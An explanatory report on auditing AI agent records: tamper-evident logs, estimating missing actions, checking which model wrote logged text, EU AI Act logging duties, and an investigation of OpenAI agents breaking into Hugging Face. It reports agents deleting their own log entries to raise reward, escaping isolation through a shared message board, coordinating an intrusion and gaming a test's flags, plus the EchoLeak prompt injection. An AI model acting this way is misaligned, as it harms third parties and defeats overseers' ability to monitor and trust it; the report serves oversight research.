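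The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. Every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder also sealed the batch. With one event per step, recording and sealing the shop's 400-step run would take less than a fifth of a second in total.

The developers estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation on a test network. At the lower rate, anchoring a year of the shop's nightly runs would cost about $3.35.

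The workloads were mostly synthetic. The developers checked the recording time on five real runs of a coding agent, but these contained only 38 events in total. They also didn't test the competing services, so they compared anchoring methods by reasoning about trust rather than by measuring.

### Opening three events without the rest

The shop may want to show the customer her email, the order list and the cancellation without revealing what other customers wrote. The Flight Recorder allows this by storing each event's content in a separate encrypted file. The chain and the trees contain only a hash of that content and a few readable details, such as the tool's name and the time.

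The recorder derives a key for each batch from a master secret, then a key for each event from the batch key and the event's identifier. The shop gives the customer the keys to three events. She decrypts the events, checks that the text matches the hashes in the log, and uses the Merkle proofs to check those entries against the anchored root. She can't work out any other event's key from these three.

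If a court ordered the shop to hand over a batch key, the recipient could open every event in that batch. The shop also chooses which events to open, so it could disclose the cancellation and withhold the order list, although the readable details would show that another event existed.

Deleting personal data is harder in a chained log. Sharif's draft replaces a deleted entry with a marker that keeps the original's hash, so that checking software can accept the break. With the Flight Recorder, an operator can destroy a key instead of the entry, but destroying the event's own key isn't enough, because the software can derive it again from the batch key.

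### A sealed entry can be false

Hashes and signatures protect an entry from the moment the recorder writes it, but they don't show that the entry was true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding harness aider and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

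If an attacker takes over the machine that runs the recorder, entries anchored before the break-in stay protected, but the recorder will seal false new entries just as securely as true ones.

These methods also do not show that a log is complete, a goal that *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes. Deleting a finished entry breaks the chain, but an entry that the recorder never wrote leaves no gap. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent took only the actions in its log. In the other, it also took an action that broke a rule and left that action out of the log. The log, hashes and signatures are identical in both, so checking the log alone cannot show which history occurred.

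Log entries can go missing without any intent to deceive. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one similar problem left tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. Agents can also cause gaps. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites experiments in which agents deleted their own log entries when this raised their reward, sometimes without being asked.

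### Recording outside the agent's reach

To address this, Dai and colleagues added a second log that the harness couldn't edit. They placed one recorder between the harness and the model to copy every request and reply. Another recorded which programs ran and which files changed. Software then compared this second log with the harness's own. Anything found only in the second log had been omitted from the harness's log, and anything found only in the harness's log had been invented or altered.

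The comparison caught all 28 false records that had passed the hash check. In 84 further runs, with rules the researchers had fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 planted alterations and flagged no unaltered records. In earlier runs, Claude Sonnet 5 had noticed only 49% of alterations by reading the harness's record alone. Comparing the record with a second log therefore protects much better against alteration than reading one log more carefully. But none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

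Whether a second log reveals a false record depends on where it gets its information. In another experiment, the harness changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before the model saw it, so the copy of the model's input also showed a pass. The other recorder had stored the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the software test had failed.

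The operator still controls this second log. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a log kept within the operator's own systems can provide tamper evidence, but the reader must still trust the operator. The model provider may have independent copies of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the outside log exactly. Their runs lasted at most seven minutes, so the method is still untested on overnight runs.

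### Comparing the log with other systems

The systems an agent acts on often keep their own logs. Zhao gives a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The mismatch doesn't prove who sent the fourth email. The agent may have sent it by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao recommends naming a second record-keeper for every important type of action and routinely comparing the two logs.

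For the shop, the mail server is one such source. If the customer had sent a second email naming the pushchair, the server would have it even if the agent's log didn't. The shop runs the mail server and order database itself, so their records can expose a faulty agent but would reassure a suspicious customer less than records from the courier or payment company.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that such outside services produce the evidence directly. Each service would sign a receipt for every request from an agent, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and post it to a transparency log. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond. But services have to choose to issue receipts, and Figuera acknowledges that none did when the proposal appeared in mid-2026. A dishonest service could also sign a false receipt, and the transparency log could leave some receipts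 out of its search results.

### Counting what is missing

If every action gets the next number in a sequence, a missing entry leaves a gap. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate counters for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes and delegated tasks. Counters can't reveal an action taken through a route that has no counter.

Theodoro tested how well the true number of actions can be estimated from gaps in the numbering of surviving entries. When simulated logs lost entries one at a time, the estimated range contained the true number 94% of the time. The range never contained it when the logs lost 12 consecutive actions at once, and contained it in only 0.2% of cases when 5% of actions bypassed the counter.

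Without a reliable counter, an auditor can use capture-recapture, a method for estimating the size of a hidden population from overlapping lists. Suppose the agent's log contains 90 changes to orders and the order database shows 80, with 72 in both. There are 18 changes only in the log and 8 only in the database. If the two lists miss changes independently of each other, the estimated number missing from both is

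18 × 8 / 72 = 2

Theodoro tried a version of this on a system whose logging software was repeatedly shut down and restarted. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs (97%). Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 90%. Without the record of what had changed by the end of the run, the estimate relied on two activity logs that failed at the same moments, and the range was right in only 10 of the 277 runs.

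The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs were more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state. The success rate dropped to 19%, but the estimates looked as precise as before. Even with a good estimate, the shop would know only that about two changes to orders are missing from both lists, not which customers they affected.

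## How can one check that the logged text came from the stated model?

A complete, unaltered log can still name the wrong model, because the shop records whatever name the provider reports. A provider could save money by answering with a smaller model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to cut costs, such as storing the weights less precisely, dropping part of the input or reusing the answer to a similar request.

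Companies can also serve the wrong model or use the wrong settings by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. It also cites tests of companies that serve the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version.

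The shop's own staff could also have falsified the text. If the agent's reasoning at step 30 had mentioned a planted instruction, an employee could have replaced that reasoning with a harmless sentence about the top row before the recorder sealed the entry.

### Why running the model again isn't enough

An auditor can give the stated model the same input and compare its output with the logged text. The two can differ even if the log names the right model, because the software chooses each token with some randomness and rounding can vary between runs.

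Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is handling at once. The differences are tiny, but they can decide a near tie between two tokens, and from then on the model is continuing a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one input 1,000 times on a large Qwen model, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

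These differences are reproducible if someone records enough about the run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduced results bit for bit by fixing the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the work was split across GPUs, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. The only exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. *Vosti* (2026) instead describes a serving system that removes the variation, so results stay identical however busy the system is, as long as the model and setup stay the same.

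An operator of an open-weight model can use either approach. A customer of a closed model usually can't, and may not even control the sampling settings. Google's models ignore the customer's temperature setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward, according to Google documentation cited in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026).

### Comparing the text token by token

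Karvonen and colleagues developed a test called Token-DiFR that tolerates small rounding differences. It works like this:

1. The provider generates the text with a known random seed, so that an auditor can draw the same random numbers.
2. The auditor gives the input and the logged output to a trusted copy of the model, which processes them in one pass.
3. At each position, the copy gives every possible next token a score. The software adds that token's random number, multiplied by the temperature, and the token with the highest total is the one the copy would have chosen.
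4. The auditor subtracts the logged token's total from the highest total.
5. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs.

If ℓ is a token's score, *g* its random number and *T* the temperature, the gap at one position is

gap = [ℓ(copy's token) + *T* × *g*(copy's token)] − [ℓ(logged token) + *T* × *g*(logged token)]

Suppose a logged token in step 30 is "top", with a total of 3.10, and the copy would have chosen "first", with 3.12. The gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding, while a gap of 2.5 would be much harder to explain. The mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons, because the copy predicts each later token from the logged text rather than its own choices. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

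Checking a text also takes less computing time than writing it, because the copy can process many tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking takes about 1% of the compute used in the original run.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. When the provider compressed the weights from 16 bits each to 4, Token-DiFR distinguished the compressed model from the original with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. With false alarms kept below 1%, the AUC for the hardest model was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000. The shop's run contains about 235,000 tokens of reasoning, far more than this test needs.

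Smaller changes are harder to detect. Detecting compression of only the intermediate results that a model stores while it writes typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the 30-billion-weight model, even with 10,000 tokens, the standard test couldn't reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 if the honest runs came from different types of GPU. A few thousand tokens were enough when the hardware matched.

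Matching hardware would matter even more for finding a single forged order number. When the same 30-billion-weight model ran honestly on a different type of GPU from the auditor's, one token in a thousand had a gap above 4.02. On the same type, one in a thousand had a gap above 0.01. About 235 of 235,000 honest tokens would therefore exceed 4.02 on different hardware, and a forged token could easily go unnoticed among them.

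Token-DiFR requires the weights, the seed and the provider's exact sampling method, so for a closed model, only the provider or an auditor it trusts can run the test. The provider shouldn't choose the seed alone, since it could try many seeds and keep the reply it liked best.

Customers can already spot-check open-weight models by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Two companies' results were close to what they advertised, and the other three differed more. Two of those three used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating.

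### Fingerprints of the activations

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. The provider multiplies the activations for a token by a random matrix that the auditor also has, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few, and saves the result as a fingerprint. The auditor uses a trusted copy of the model to compute a fingerprint in the same way, then measures the distance between the two. The method detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 after two tokens, because the activations differ even when the compressed and original models choose the same token.

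Fingerprints take up little space and work without a shared seed. Ong's *TOPLOC* describes a similar method that needs 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, or about 8 MB for a million. However, Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and save valid fingerprints. Fingerprints can therefore show that a provider used a cheaper model, but not that the model chose the words. An auditor who suspects that someone replaced the reasoning at step 30 needs the token comparison.

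### Committing first and checking a few calls

Closed models need a method that doesn't give the auditor the weights. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose one in which the provider commits itself before it knows which calls anyone will check:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's full-precision weights.
2. During every call, it saves the information needed to reproduce each choice the model made, and sends a hash of this record with the reply.
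3. An auditor sends requests that look like a customer's, and asks for proof only after the reply has arrived.
4. The provider repeats the calculation at full precision, forcing the same choices, and proves how far the original scores were from the full-precision ones.
5. The auditor flags the call if too many tokens exceed a set distance.

The published hash prevents the provider from changing models unnoticed, but doesn't prove that the provider named the model correctly. Anyone can compute the hash of an open-weight model from its published files. With a closed model, the public has to trust the provider's claim that the hash belongs to the model it advertises.

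Guo and colleagues estimate that the record takes about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models, so a million tokens would need about 1 GB, more than 200 times the size of the text. The provider can delete the record if nobody requests an audit within a set time, so the shop would have to act before then. Saving the records slowed their test system by no more than 1%. Proving a call took 400 to 900 times as long as the original run, which is practical only because the auditor checks so few calls. A related design, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), commits to the whole computation of a 7-billion-weight model in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals only sampled parts.

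If a provider cheats on a share *p* of calls and the auditor checks *k* random ones, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a provider cheats on 1% of calls and an auditor checks 300 calls at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one cheated call is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of calls makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than 300.

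This assumes that a check always recognises a bad call. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, a single check caught 42–99% of calls in which a smaller model had answered, but only 1.3–10.3% of those in which the right model had used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. If *d* is this detection rate, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*k*:

| What the provider does on 1% of calls | Chance of catching it with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
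|---|---|---|
| Anything, if every check is conclusive | 95% | 299 |
| Uses a smaller model | 72–95% | About 300 to 710 |
| Uses 8-bit numbers | 4–27% | About 2,900 to 23,000 |

Guo and colleagues designed the scheme to catch providers that save money by cheating on at least 10% of requests. It is much less useful for detecting a single altered reply. If the provider had tampered only with step 30, 300 checks of other calls would almost certainly find nothing.

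### Secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a secure enclave, an isolated area that the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip signs a statement containing a hash of the software it loaded. If that software includes the model, a reader can check the signature and hash without rerunning anything. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100, far less than any cryptographic proof causes.

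But this method requires the reader to trust the chip's manufacturer, keys and built-in software. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes extract secrets by measuring side effects such as timing. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's own paper on the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee. This matters when the suspect is the provider, which may have physical access to the chips. Song adds that the method works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

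### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a model with a published commitment computed a given result, without revealing the weights. The reader relies on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer. These proofs work with whole numbers, so developers usually convert the model into an integer version with fixed rounding, and the provider has to use that version to answer customers.

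The computational overhead of provable inference has fallen but is still high. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve in November, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a system for open-weight models that doesn't fully hide the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the computation.

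| System | Model size | Time | Compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 401 billion weights | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU | 71–93 times the time needed to read the same text |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41–50 times |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 341 times |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | 13.9 hours per reply | Not given |

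Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the proof took 21 minutes, and running the integer model took nearly all the remaining time.

Input length is a bigger obstacle for the shop than price. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time and Solberg tested Sable on up to 16,384, but the shop's agent had about 75,000 tokens in its input by step 30. According to Solberg, FlashProve also checks only one output token by default and doesn't check random sampling. Sable covers every token of a reply, including the sampling, but its integer model picks the same most likely token as the original model at only 86.3% of positions. A Sable proof therefore can't show that the original model wrote the logged text.

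Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid the integer version by checking random parts of the ordinary computation within a rounding tolerance. Under the default settings, a provider could get nearly half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song chose this limit because common ways to save money, such as using a smaller model, affect nearly all of a reply. The main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

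### What a successful check proves

A successful check of the text at step 30 would show that the stated model could have produced that text from this input. Even a cryptographic proof doesn't show when or on which machine the model ran. Song explains that the proof shows only that the provider has a valid record of the computation, which the provider could have recomputed later.

The model's input may be false. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that a provider that runs an agent's tools could invent their results, and that existing proofs cover only the model's computation. The shop could also run the genuine model on an altered copy of the customer's email. Every token would match, so to detect the change the auditor would have to compare that copy with the one on the mail server.

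A match also doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful. Token-DiFR would pass a sentence that gives a false reason, because the model did write it.

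## What does the law require to be kept, and who may read it?

All these checks work only if someone has kept the record and lets an auditor read it. The European Union's AI Act makes this a legal duty for some agents, depending on what organisations use them for.

The duties apply mainly to high-risk systems. Some are safety components in products such as medical devices. Others have uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under the provider's own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds and runs its own loan agent is both provider and deployer.

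### Four duties in the AI Act

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event logging (Article 12) | Provider | Building the system so that it can record events automatically | December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses, August 2, 2028 for products |
| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Keeping the logs they control | The same dates |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | Telling the authorities about serious incidents | August 2, 2026 |
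| Explanations (Article 86) | Deployer | Explaining an Annex III decision to a person it affects | August 2, 2026 |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system once it is on the market, and check how it operates. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

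Deployers must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless another law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces a clause that requires providers to keep logs too. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a bank that rents an agent running on a supplier's servers may hold little of what an auditor needs.

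Serious incidents include serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. The provider has up to 15 days to report one, and less in severe cases, according to *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for software teams. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, under the European Commission's *Article 73*. A deployer that discovers an incident must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities.

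People have a right to an explanation of a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, if they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The logging and retention duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, contains the new dates.

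The Omnibus kept the August 2026 date for Articles 73 and 86, which are in a different chapter from the rules it postponed. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk. Read literally, the duties to report and explain already apply, while the rules that determine which systems they cover do not. The Omnibus doesn't resolve this, so someone whose bank refuses them a loan today can't count on Article 86 for an explanation.

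High-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. For agents, how long the exemption lasts may depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change, because operators often replace it.

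### Whether the duties cover reasoning

None of the four duties mentions an agent's reasoning. Article 12 refers only to "events", and even the detailed list for biometric systems doesn't include how the system arrived at a match. One could reasonably argue that a log without reasoning fails to help people identify risks, since an error like the shop agent's misreading may first become visible in the reasoning. A provider could answer that inputs, tool calls and results are enough.

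If the harness saves reasoning automatically, the reasoning probably becomes part of the logs that the deployer must keep. This gives an operator that doesn't want to keep reasoning a motive not to record it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. Many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which these logs don't capture. In a loan decision, for example, the log might show that an employee clicked "approve" but not what they thought they were responsible for checking.

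A bank that builds an agent on another company's model could also ask for readable reasoning in the written agreement that the Act requires between the two companies. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply. But if Article 12 doesn't require reasoning, the model's developer can refuse.

### The cancelled order and a refused loan

Annex III doesn't include order handling, so none of the four duties applies to the shop. Its customer has no right under Article 86 to learn why the agent cancelled the pushchair, and the Act doesn't require the shop to keep the transcript.

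Credit assessment is on the list. Suppose a bank's agent refuses someone a loan because it mistook an old payslip for the current one. Once all the rules apply, the bank will have to tell the applicant that it uses the agent, keep the logs and explain the decision on request. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. "Insufficient income" alone would be of little use to this applicant, who would need to know which income figure the agent used.

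The agent's reasoning may leave out the real cause of its decision, so the bank can't safely copy its explanation from that reasoning. The bank would do better to trace the income figure to its source and test whether the agent approves the loan when given the correct payslip.

The mistaken refusal probably isn't a serious incident, but it could be one if the agent discriminated against the applicant in breach of EU law. A provider already subject to equivalent reporting rules has a narrower duty under Article 73.

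Article 86 may add little in practice. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc points out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already contains an equivalent right, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide one.

### Who can demand the records

The EU's AI Office supervises agents whose developer also made the underlying model, with exceptions, including some systems provided by banks. National authorities supervise most others. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to order access to a system and explanations of it, inspect premises, copy records and appoint independent experts. The Office can also order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance. That wording is broad enough to include reasoning text, although Article 12 doesn't mention reasoning text.

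A retention order can preserve only records that still exist. The Office may act on a complaint, but if the company deletes transcripts after a month, a complaint made in the second month will come too late to save them.

People affected by a decision don't receive these records. The AI Office may use information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the Act, so the shop's customer couldn't expect to get a transcript from the Office for a lawsuit.

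### Standards that could settle the details

Two draft standards could define adequate logging. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft in September. The international standard covers common logging capabilities, requirements and a model for organising the information, and it is designed for use with a risk management system.

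iTeh Standards lists planned European publication dates of May 2027 for *prEN 18229-1* and June 2027 for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. That leaves providers about six months before the first logging duties begin.

Following a standard is voluntary but can have legal effect. If the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The final standards could therefore have more influence than the short text of Article 12 on whether companies log full inputs and reasoning.

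### Reporting in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. In May 2026, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, pointed out that no federal framework required companies to let independent assessors examine the risks of agents they use internally. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. These include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, but a cancelled order or mistaken loan refusal wouldn't qualify.

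### Reasons to delete or withhold records

Agent logs contain a lot of personal data, which the GDPR allows organisations to keep only as long as they need it for a specific purpose. The AI Act doesn't override this. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A bank with a high-risk agent could cite that minimum, but the shop would have to show that it needs a night's emails for its own purposes, such as handling complaints. It would struggle to justify keeping them forever in case someone wanted an audit.

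Contracts can also require deletion. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers zero-retention agreements. These agreements protect confidential data, and the operator can still keep its own log, but an auditor can't compare that log with the provider's copy. The agreements may also remove the only readable version of the reasoning. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting who qualifies, which could reduce some kinds of misuse but wouldn't help an auditor investigate the customers who do qualify.

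Developers also treat raw reasoning as a trade secret. The Omnibus protects business secrets when the AI Office opens its files to a company under investigation, but it doesn't stop the Office from using or disclosing information needed to prove an infringement. A developer's secrecy is therefore a much greater obstacle to a customer than to the regulator.

Someone harmed by an agent may have only their own records of what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Hugging Face's analysis identified about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face could establish much of what the agents had done to its systems,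 but OpenAI held the agents' reasoning. The shop's customer would have even less, probably just her email and a cancellation notice.

### What investigators should receive

Ezell and colleagues propose that companies put some information in every incident report and keep other information for investigators who ask for it. Companies could then share sensitive material less widely without destroying it.

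| Type of information | In every report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted log or the relevant non-sensitive parts | All inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, including reasoning |
| The system | Exact version, public documentation and non-sensitive settings | Training details, test results and a history of changes |
| Tools | What each tool is, its version and what it lets the agent do | The agent's calls, the results and errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

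For serious incidents, they also want companies to offer secure access to the harness code and the model, so that investigators can reproduce what happened. Companies would keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation required it. They could also keep logs longer for riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or making purchases through users' accounts. The shop's agent can change orders, so its logs might be worth keeping longer too, even though the AI Act doesn't classify it as high-risk.

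Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack but leave out the information needed to determine why the model complied. It may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning. They would also need the history of changes to Copilot's defences to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

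### METR's call for independent investigations

Even a complete log of an incident might not show why a model was inclined to behave as it did. METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (July 2026) calls for companies to track incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

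The Decoder describes questions about the agent's behaviour, including how its reasoning developed, whether it deceived people and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also describes questions about what caused the behaviour, such as whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

Investigators would need complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. They would also search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This goes well beyond the logs that the AI Act covers.

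Cost is one objection. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower initial ones to establish basic facts sooner. In August, it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to investigate incidents. Regulators could also make companies pay. The AI Office can already recover its supervision and enforcement costs from companies that break the rules.

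Security is harder to resolve, because outside investigators give attackers another target. METR had two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an investigator with raw transcripts and access to unreleased models would be a more attractive target. Ezell and colleagues recommend options such as on-site access, which would let the developer keep the most sensitive material on its own systems.

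Companies might also record or disclose less if they expected investigators to use the material against them. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about liability can discourage full reporting. Voluntary access reduces some of this fear but gives companies considerable control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), participants could redact their non-public information and withdraw at any point.

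A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the report on the Hugging Face incident, objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, and, if companies wouldn't agree, a law to compel it after sufficiently serious incidents. Such a law would also need to require companies to keep records before anything goes wrong.

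## What did investigators learn from rebuilding a real incident?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, shows how much an audit can establish when there is far more text than anyone could read.

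### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. In each task, an agent has to use one particular vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

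OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on July 7 and meant to keep them apart and off the internet. On July 8, some found a way to leave messages in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. They found exposed user credentials on July 10, ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and lost access on July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the break-in on July 20.

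About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators call HPIM, short for "highly persistent internal model". Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), all this effort did not raise the agents' scores.

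Outsiders soon asked how the agents had rationalised their behaviour, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### The evidence and the effort

| What the investigators had | Amount |
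|---|---|
| Transcripts with raw reasoning | About 1,300, many with millions of tokens |
| Messages and files from the board | Over 70,000, spread across 1.2 million entries |
| Conversations with OpenAI researchers | Nine people in some depth |
| Time at OpenAI | Six days over three visits |
| Model credits, free from OpenAI | About $400,000 |

Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, so models could read the same amount in under four minutes. The cost came to about $300 per transcript, including all the follow-up analysis.

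The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. The investigators themselves read many of the board's messages, along with selected passages from the transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings.

### Finding out how much was missing

At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. To check how complete this set was, they tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them.

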